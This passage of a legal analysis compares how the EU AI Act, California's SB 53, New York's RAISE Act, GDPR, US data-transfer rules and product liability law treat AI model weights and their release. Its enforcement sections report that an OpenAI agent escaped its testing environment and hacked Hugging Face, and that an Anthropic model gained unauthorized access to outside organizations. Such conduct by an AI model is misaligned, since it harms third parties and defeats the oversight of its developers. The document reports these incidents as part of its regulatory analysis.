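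New providers usually have to document only their own changes and data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, so its provider must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

The computation test is poor at detecting the removal of a model's safeguards, an important change that someone with the weights can make by fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original training compute. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that this change significantly alters the systemic risk. It could also expect the original provider to have planned for such changes. The Commission exempts providers from foreseeing the effects of modifications above the limit, which implies that their risk assessment should cover smaller ones.

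When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear whether the customer or the original provider has modified it. In its guidelines, the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor. If the weights never leave the provider's servers, this suggests that the provider modified the model.

#### Weights with a chat program

Suppose the company with the 10-billion-parameter model publishes it together with a chat program, both on terms that meet the open-source conditions. It has now released a model and a system:

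- For the **model**, Article 53(2) removes the documentation duties, but the copyright policy and training summary remain.
- For the **system**, Article 2(12) removes most of the Act. Article 50 still applies, so the program must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark the text it generates as artificial where that article requires it.

If the company offered the program as a tool for sorting job applications, the program would be a high-risk system and lose its exemption under Article 2(12), but the model would keep its separate exemption.

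If a second company downloads the weights and builds the chat program, it is the provider of the system, and the first company remains the provider of the model. National authorities would then generally supervise the system, whereas the AI Office would supervise both the model and the system if the same company had made them.

### The running example

The US company's model took 1.008 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the Act presumes systemic risk. Suppose the company has not excluded the EU and has not successfully contested the presumption:

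| Act | Is the model placed on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| (a) Posts the weights online | Yes, if people in the EU can download them |
| (b) Copies them to its own data center in France | Not by storing them there, but probably yes if it runs them in its own system, even for internal use |
| (c) Lets a foreign engineer in the United States load them | No |
| (d) Sells access over the internet | Yes, if it offers access in the EU |

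In both case (a) and case (d), the company's basic duties are to appoint an EU representative, prepare the documentation, adopt the copyright policy, publish the training summary and comply with Article 55. An open-source license would not remove any of these duties.

US export law distinguishes between published and unpublished weights much more sharply than the EU AI Act does. A company that publishes its weights to avoid a US license requirement would still face all the EU duties for a model of this size.

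### Whether the Act ever requires a company to release weights

The Act does not require a company to publish its weights. Publication is a condition of the exemption, and a company that keeps its weights private can meet the ordinary duties instead.

The only document that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish is a summary of the training content. Providers give the technical documentation to authorities on request, and give companies that build on the model information about it, though this information does not have to include the weights.

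The AI Office can demand more when it investigates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office's power to commission evaluations of a model includes access to source code. An evaluator might reasonably ask to examine the weights as well, especially to test how the model behaves without its safeguards. The company would still be giving access only to a regulator, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

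### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models. It can request information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks, and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it will start with technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers where these are not enough.

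According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

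On September 11, a Commission spokesperson, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work well against a model on the provider's own servers, which the provider can switch off, but much less well against weights that people have already downloaded.

The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concern an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports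 that in November the Commission asked for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, which could describe an unreleased model under test. But the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If the tested version came from the same run as a model already on the EU market, the Commission can argue that the duties to reduce risks and report incidents applied throughout the test. A version from a new run would be harder to bring under the Act.

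*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still examining the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month.

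## US state AI laws: weights as something to secure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most advanced models, mention weights as something a developer should protect, while the EU AI Act mentions them as something a developer can publish in return for lighter duties. The state laws regulate how a developer assesses risks, what it publishes and which incidents it reports. Neither state requires a license to post weights, copy them abroad or sell access to a model.

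California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, replaced the whole text with one that closely follows SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

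### Which models and developers the laws cover

The definitions below are from the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the new RAISE text, uses the same definitions.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| AI model | An "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs |
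| Foundation model | An AI model trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to a wide range of tasks |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning |
| Model weight | "A numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and helps turn inputs into outputs |
| Deploy | To offer a frontier model to others so that they can use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software |
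| Frontier developer | A person who has trained a frontier model, or has started to |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year |

California's definition of a model is close to the EU's definition of a system, so California does not distinguish between the two as the EU does. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes weights with a chat program has deployed one frontier model, whereas the EU would count a model and a system.

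The definition of a model weight resembles the one in Executive Order 14110 but covers only the numbers in a frontier model, which leaves the same gap for checkpoints as 4E091 did. On a literal reading, the checkpoint that the company in the running example saves after 41 trillion tokens contains no "model weights", so the provisions on weights would not cover its theft.

The finished model, at 1.008 × 10²⁶ operations, narrowly qualifies as a frontier model. California's threshold is nearly identical to the one in 4E091, but its method of counting operations is simpler. California's definition includes the original training run and later modifications, such as fine-tuning, and does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic data. A developer could therefore stay below California's threshold with a model that 4E091 would have covered.

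Companies that fine-tune someone else's model are probably outside both laws unless their own training uses a very large amount of computation. If another company downloads the 400 billion weights and trains them on a trillion more tokens, it adds 0.24 × 10²⁵ operations. The result is still a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and this company has used about 2 percent of that.

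The words "intends to use" also mean that a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, before it has any weights worth stealing.

### The duty to describe how weights are secured

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by outsiders or by its own staff. The word "modification" extends the requirement beyond theft to tampering, such as an employee secretly retraining the model to behave differently.

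Neither state sets a minimum level of security. The 2025 export rule had prescribed windowless server areas and vetted staff, but under SB 53 a developer chooses its own measures. A large developer that fails to comply with its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise little. Publication somewhat offsets that incentive, because customers and competitors can see what each company has promised. However, a developer may redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, and how it guards its weights is an obvious candidate for redaction.

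New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. A developer's framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while one in California must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may add reporting requirements, so it could ask developers for more information about weight security. Whether the office could require particular security measures is less clear.

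The size test leaves a gap because a startup can raise enough money from investors to train a frontier model while its revenues are still below $500 million. Neither law then requires it to have a framework or explain how it protects the weights. It must still publish a short report when it deploys the model and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers.

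### When a developer must report stolen weights

All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". One of the four kinds is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's control), if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has.

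This provision requires the company to report a theft only if the theft leads to injury or death. The company has nothing to report if a thief copies the 400-gigabyte file and keeps it. But if the thief uses the model a year later to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the company must report, provided it finds out that its model was involved.

Both states also require a report to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This doesn't fill the gap, because a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a critical safety incident of this kind, even if the thief is dangerous.

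The narrow wording was deliberate. A late amendment to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also narrowed its wording. The original RAISE Act treated the compromise or release of weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The amendment removed that wording.

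Under a narrow reporting duty, companies don't have to disclose every failed or trivial intrusion. But when model weights are stolen, an early report is much more useful than a late one because the government can warn likely targets before anyone is hurt. The European Commission classifies the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, so a company that supplies a model with systemic risk in both the EU and California could have to report a theft in the EU but not in California.

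SB 53's whistleblower rules define an incident involving weights more broadly: it can concern any foundation model, and damage to property is enough. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the duty to report. The rules cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, so an engineer who guards the weights of a smaller model at a frontier developer may qualify. The employer then cannot retaliate against the engineer for telling the Attorney General about a violation of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

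California can also use older laws against a developer. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during testing, so a duty to protect the weights from theft would have done little to prevent it.

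### Posting weights and selling access

Posting weights is deployment under both laws. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, modification and combination with other software, which is what people do with downloaded weights. The reference to "unreleased" weights also implies that a developer can release them. Both points count against an objection the company could raise, that a file of numbers is not an "engineered or machine-based system" until someone runs it. Selling access is also deployment, because customers get the model for use.

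Suppose the company in the running example has revenues above $500 million. The two cases then compare as follows:

| | (a) Posts the weights online | (d) Keeps them private and sells access |
|---|---|---|
| Is this deployment? | Yes | Yes |
| When is the transparency report due? | By the time of the upload | By the time customers get access |
| Must the framework cover the security of these weights? | Only until the upload | Yes, for as long as they stay unreleased |
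| Can unauthorized access to them be an incident? | Hardly, since anyone may copy them | Yes, if it results in death or injury |
| Must the company report other critical safety incidents? | Yes | Yes |

The transparency report includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which for an open-weight model would include the restrictions in its license. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's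 control.

Neither law prohibits the company from publishing the weights if its assessment finds serious risks. The company must follow its own framework, which must describe how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

When the company assesses the risk, it can leave out information that the public can already get in much the same form from somewhere "other than a foundation model". That includes a textbook but not a competitor's open-weight model, so the company cannot justify its upload by pointing out that Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the same answers. This is nearly the opposite of BIS's approach in 2025, when a better open model was a reason not to control a closed one.

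After the upload, the company cannot control the copies, but it keeps some of its reporting duty. It must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models. If a copy downloaded by a stranger causes a catastrophe, the company must report the incident once it learns of it. It is unclear whether a heavily fine-tuned copy still counts as one of the company's models.

From 2027, New York will also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, even partly in the state, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The developer would need to file whether it released the weights or sold access to the model, because anyone in New York could get the model either way.

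The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day and applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define. It probably doesn't apply to a New York business that runs downloaded weights, because only large frontier developers have a duty to file.

### SB 1047 and the problem of shutting down released copies

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The final text of the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, as well as some expensive fine-tuned versions.

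Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Supporters of open models objected to this duty in earlier versions of the bill. A developer can switch off its own servers but not copies on other people's computers. If the duty had applied to every copy, a developer could never have complied after posting weights, and the bill would in effect have banned open-weight models above the threshold.

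The legislature amended the bill to meet this objection. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model and the operation of any model or derivative "controlled by a developer". The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty clearly did not cover downloaded copies. The company in case (a) would have needed the ability to stop only the copies it ran itself, while a shutdown in case (d) would have ended everyone's access.

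The amendment made the duty possible to meet, but the shutdown would be least useful for models that nobody could recall. For those, the bill relied on a provision that barred a developer from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer had to consider what others might do with the weights, and its testing had to cover later changes, including the removal of safeguards.

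The definition of a derivative was badly suited to this purpose. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and people can often remove safeguards for far less.

SB 53 kept the definition of a model weight almost word for word, along with the 10²⁶ threshold and protection for whistleblowers. It replaced or dropped most of the rest:

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
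|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | No duty |
| Release | Prohibited at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Security | Reasonable protections before training, including against sophisticated attackers | Large developers publish and follow their own practices |
| Stolen weights | Report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Report within 15 days if the theft results in death or injury |
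| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but large developers must describe their use of outside assessors |

SB 1047 also treated the "inadvertent release" and "escape" of weights as possible incidents. SB 53 uses neither term, though an accidental leak might involve unauthorized access, and its loss-of-control provision could cover a model that copied its own weights elsewhere. In either case, a report would generally be required only if someone had been hurt.

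### The June 2026 executive order and models before release

The federal government has asked developers for early access to models without requiring it. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, President Trump told several agencies to set up a voluntary framework within 60 days. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model".
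2. It can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out advanced cyber tasks. The order does not mention weights or a number of training operations, so a small model that is very good at hacking could be covered even though it would be far below the threshold in SB 53. Because the tests are secret, developers have to ask whether their models are covered.

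Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Posting weights is plainly a form of publication. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export license for two models it had already released. This requirement does not conflict with the text of section 3(c), which limits only what agencies can do under the order's section on frontier models. A later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, such as the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic also could not have relied on section 3(c) in court, because the order creates no rights that a company could enforce.

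A developer that takes part still has to follow the state laws. Giving the government a model mainly for evaluation is not deployment under SB 53, because the definition excludes access for that purpose. But the developer has probably deployed the model once trusted partners use it to protect their own networks, so its transparency report would be due then, possibly weeks before the public release.

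### Whether federal law overrides the state laws

A federal statute could displace both state laws, and SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted" by federal law. The June 2026 order contains nothing about state AI laws, but the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against one of them, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). That law covers a different subject from SB 53.

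Members of Congress made several proposals during 2026:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Pillsbury describes it as covering only certain state laws.
- In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.
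- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate draft would affect open weights the most, because a power to block a model is useful only before its weights are uploaded. It would create a federal limit on releases similar to the one California dropped after the veto.

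None of this had become law by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53 therefore remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Both states have also prepared for a narrower federal law. Each can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer can then comply with the state's requirement by meeting the federal one. In New York, the developer must still send the state a copy of each report. A federal rule that required companies to report every serious theft of weights could qualify, since the federal standard may be stricter than the state's. A company that chose to follow that rule would then break state law if it failed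 to report such a theft.

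## Weights as data: privacy, data-transfer and liability law

The state laws on frontier models treat weights as something a developer should protect from theft. Three other bodies of law depend more on what the weights contain or do. Privacy law applies if the weights contain information about people. A US rule on data transfers may apply if a model can reproduce certain sensitive data. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a developer's liability may depend on whether weights are software or information. None of the three has a threshold for training operations, so they can apply to small models too.

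### Personal data in a file of numbers

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The organization that decides why and how to process such data, called the controller, needs a legal basis for doing so. Storing data and sending it to someone both count as processing, so if a model's weights contain personal data, GDPR duties still apply after training whenever someone stores, copies or publishes the weights.

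#### The Hamburg paper: no personal data in the weights

In July 2024, the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg concluded that large language models do not store personal data. The argument in the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) has four steps:

1. A tokenizer cuts the training text into fragments. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
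2. Training records how the fragments relate to each other. The model learns, for example, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. ("Mühe" is the German word for effort.)
3. In the cases that the EU's Court of Justice had decided, the data pointed to a particular person or to something connected with one. Exam answers and vehicle identification numbers are examples.
4. Neither the fragments nor the relationships between them point to anyone, so they are not personal data.

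The commissioner cites a similar view from Denmark's authority, which compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

The fourth step is questionable. An ordinary text file also consists of small units stored as numbers, and no single letter in it identifies anybody. The Hamburg commissioner answers a related point about encryption by noting that a key restores an encrypted text completely, while no key restores a model's training data. This shows that most of the training data is gone, but some may remain.

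Researchers have extracted training data from models. The Hamburg commissioner replies that a match can be a coincidence, that getting around a developer's safeguards may break German law, and that extraction takes disproportionate effort. One research team put the cost of its queries at $200, but the commissioner says this figure leaves out the team's expertise and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of training data. An attacker can sometimes check a result without the training data, however, for example by calling an extracted phone number.

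#### The European Data Protection Board: it depends on extraction

A model trained on personal data can itself fall within the definition of personal data, according to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued the opinion in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's authority. Training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even when only software can read it.

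Some models contain personal data because providing it is their purpose, such as a model that a developer fine-tunes on one person's recordings to imitate their voice. For other models, the authorities must decide case by case. The EDPB considers a model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

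1. that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
2. that someone could obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident

The assessment covers all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It depends on the cost and time required, the available technology, how unusual the training records are, and who can obtain the model.

The extracted information must also relate to an identifiable person. A user who recovers one of the first names in microgpt's training data, for example, learns nothing about any particular person. A model fine-tuned on a clinic's letters to its patients would be much harder to defend as anonymous.

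The test is hard for a large model to pass. If the model in the running example memorized only one in a billion of its 42 trillion training tokens, that would still be 42,000 tokens, and a few could be enough to reveal someone's address.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous needs evidence. The EDPB's examples include how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data before training, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights. The EDPB also expects developers to test the model against known attacks, although a passed test is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm the claim from the developer's documents, it can conclude that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance.

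The two positions lead to different duties:

| | Hamburg commissioner | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Do weights contain personal data? | No | Yes, unless both likelihoods are insignificant |
| Does the GDPR cover storing them? | No | Yes, if they are not anonymous |
| What can people ask a company to correct or erase? | The system's input and output | Possibly data in the model as well |
| Does unlawful training affect a company that later uses the model? | No | It may, if the model is not anonymous |

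They agree that the GDPR applies to training on personal data and to outputs that contain it.

#### Later guidance and rulings

The EDPB's opinion guides national authorities, but the Court of Justice has the final say on what the GDPR means. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, opened a public consultation on AI models. The BfDI (2025) wrote in its announcement that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, a position closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's.

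In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy without the commenters' names. It held that such data can be personal for an organization that can link it to people, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. The case did not concern AI, but its approach suggests that the same weights file could be personal data for one holder and not for another.

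*Language models with and without personal data*, an article by the law firm VISCHER, had suggested something similar. It argues that a model contains only the small amount of personal data it has memorized, usually because the data appeared often in training. Since it takes the right prompt to draw that data out, whether the model counts as containing personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. This test fits the way language models work better than classifying the whole file at once, but it is hard to apply to open weights because the developer cannot know what prompts strangers will try.

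Under a 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy act, personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported that the Hamburg paper had dismayed Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill. The amendment doesn't make every model personal information, because a model must be able to output personal information and the act excludes much publicly available information from that category.

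### Posting weights that nobody can recall

Under the EDPB's test, publishing weights can change their legal status. Only employees have access to an internal model, but the EDPB notes that an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods on a public one. The same 400-gigabyte file could therefore be anonymous on a company's servers and contain personal data once the company posts it.

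Filters also give less protection in case (a), because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter and extract the data directly. In case (d), the company sells access over the internet and can block answers that contain someone's address, which lowers the likelihood of obtaining the data through queries.

If an authority finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB lists several possible measures:

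- a fine
- a temporary limit on processing
- erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset
- erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if erasing part of the dataset is not possible

An order to erase a model must be proportionate, and an authority can consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. Like a recall under the AI Act, such an order has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

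The GDPR partly addresses this problem. If a controller has made personal data public and must erase it, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. A developer could post a notice and a corrected version of the weights, but it has no list of everyone who downloaded the old version. Objections are therefore most useful before the upload. The EDPB suggests two safeguards that would help: waiting a reasonable period between collecting the data and using it, and letting people opt out from the start.

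A company that downloads the weights and uses them can also be a controller. If the model is not anonymous, the EDPB expects the company to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks. The Hamburg commissioner, by contrast, considers only the developer responsible for violations during training.

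If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful. The developer can still face penalties for the training itself.

Unlike the EU AI Act, the GDPR has no general exemption for open weights. A developer that publishes its weights to avoid some of the AI Act's documentation duties may have to prepare more evidence under the GDPR, because it is harder to show that a public file is anonymous.

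### Copies of songs and photographs

Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law, whether weights contain copies of the works in the training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled on November 11, 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs, which simple prompts could bring out almost unchanged. It held that fixing the lyrics in the parameters was reproduction under copyright law, even though the parameters only express probabilities. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had accepted that an intangible object could be an "infringing copy" but decided that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not one, because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The rulings differ partly because GEMA, a German music rights society, could show that the model output the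 lyrics. They also differ because the Munich court based its view of what a copy is on what people could get out of the weights, while the London court considered whether the weights held the works themselves. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Under the Munich court's reasoning, each upload or download of such weights could make another copy of the songs.

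### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US Justice Department restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The department published the rule (28 CFR part 202) in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). Its main prohibitions took effect on April 8, 2025, and it was still in force in July 2026, according to the contents list in eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

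The National Security Division's *Data Security Program* (2025) explains that the department's program fills a gap in export controls, which do not address the flow of sensitive personal data. A company may therefore have to check the same weights twice, once for whether they are "technology" under the EAR and once for the data they can reveal.

The rule covers health and financial data, precise locations, biometric identifiers, genetic and related data, and certain combinations of personal identifiers. Most of its limits apply only above a "bulk" threshold, which for health data is 10,000 US persons. Removing names does not take data outside the rule. The Justice Department argued in the Federal Register that people can often re-identify anonymized data by combining datasets, and that even data nobody can re-identify may reveal weaknesses in a population. The GDPR, by contrast, stops applying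 once data is anonymous.

#### The department's chatbot example

The rule prohibits US persons from knowingly engaging in "data brokerage" with a country of concern or a covered person. Covered persons include companies based in those countries and people who mainly live there. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal, where the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people concerned.

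The Federal Register text applies this to an AI model. A US subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans. It then sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The department reasons as follows:

1. The subsidiary is a US person, so the prohibition applies to it.
2. The chatbot can reproduce the health data in answer to a prompt, although this is not its main commercial use.
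3. The subsidiary knows this, or should know it.
4. Its parent is a covered person and did not collect the data from the patients.
5. The subscription therefore licenses access to the data, even though the contract does not mention the data. The transaction is prohibited.

The department accepts that using a chatbot does not necessarily "involve access" to its training data. It treats this case differently because this chatbot can disclose the data and its owner should know that. This reasoning would not apply if the subsidiary had tested the model properly and found no way to extract the data.

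No weights change hands in the example, which resembles case (d). The department is concerned with the answers, so it does not have to show that a prompt releases technology, which is the weak point in the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Its reasoning is also narrower, since under it the subsidiary could still sell the parent a chatbot that cannot reproduce the data.

The example is less clear about how much of the bulk data a model must be able to reproduce, since it refers to the data as a whole. A model that has memorized three patients' records can hardly disclose data on more than 10,000 people, so its developer could argue that the example does not apply.

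A second example comes closer to a transfer of weights. A US gambling company uses an algorithm that was trained on bulk identifiers and can reveal the raw data. The US subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern licenses the algorithm to obtain that data and shares the algorithm with its parent. The department treats this as prohibited evasion because the subsidiary's purpose is to pass on the data, even though it hands over only the algorithm.

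#### Applying the rule to the running example

Most developers train on public web pages, and the rule excludes data lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media. But if a developer also trains on private health records of 50,000 Americans and knows its model can reproduce them, no exemption applies.

| Act | Likely result under part 202 |
|---|---|
| (a) Posts the weights online for free | Probably not data brokerage, because nobody pays |
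| (b) Copies them to a Chinese cloud company's data center | Allowed only if the company meets the government's security requirements |
| (c) Lets a Chinese engineer in the United States load them | Generally not covered, because the rule treats anyone in the United States as a US person |
| (d) Sells access to customers in China | Prohibited |

The result for case (a) is surprising, because the upload gives Chinese users everything the prohibited subscription would, and more. The result follows from the definition of data brokerage. The Justice Department wrote in the Federal Register that commercial arrangements "by their nature" involve consideration, meaning something of value in return. In another example, the department does not count it as data brokerage when a US researcher shares bulk genetic data with a co-author in a country of concern and neither pays the other.

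A free download looks similar, but the company cannot be certain. Open weights are released under a license, and the department refused a request to limit the whole definition to exchanges for consideration. A company that collects users' contact details or expects to sell them other services also gets something in return. If a company posted the weights to get the records to a Chinese partner, the ban on evasion would apply.

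If the upload did count as data brokerage, a US person providing bulk data to any other foreign person, such as a French company, would have to forbid the recipient by contract from passing it on through data brokerage to a country of concern or a covered person. The US person would also have to report known or suspected violations within 14 days. A license could include the ban, but this would restrict redistribution, so the company might lose the EAR's exemption for published items and the EU's exemption for open-source models.

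Part 202 treats the engineer in case (c) differently than the EAR's deemed-export rule does. A Chinese citizen working in California is a US person unless the government has individually designated them. An employee who works from China is a covered person, and giving them access to the records through the model would have to meet the security requirements.

The rule also exempts "informational materials", as the Berman Amendment requires. The department limits the term to expressive material and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". A developer would therefore find it hard to claim the exemption for a transfer of weights, although a court could read the amendment more broadly.

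### Product liability: software or information

EU Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. A leak of personal information alone does not make a manufacturer liable under the directive, though the GDPR provides a separate right to compensation.

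The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. Weights that a company posted in November 2026 would therefore come under the old rules, and a new version released in January 2027 would come under the new ones. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its recitals give AI systems as an example and state that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of e-books and media files or "the mere source code of software".

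In case (d), the company supplies a working AI system, which is software. In case (a), it supplies only a file of numbers, and there are arguments on both sides:

- **Information:** As under the EAR, one can object that the file contains no instructions. Even source code, which does contain instructions, is not a product by itself.
- **Software:** An e-book can cause harm only if a reader acts on it, whereas a computer uses weights directly. The recitals give software's ability to cause damage "through its execution" as a reason for covering it. The directive also counts digital manufacturing files, such as those for 3D printers, as products.

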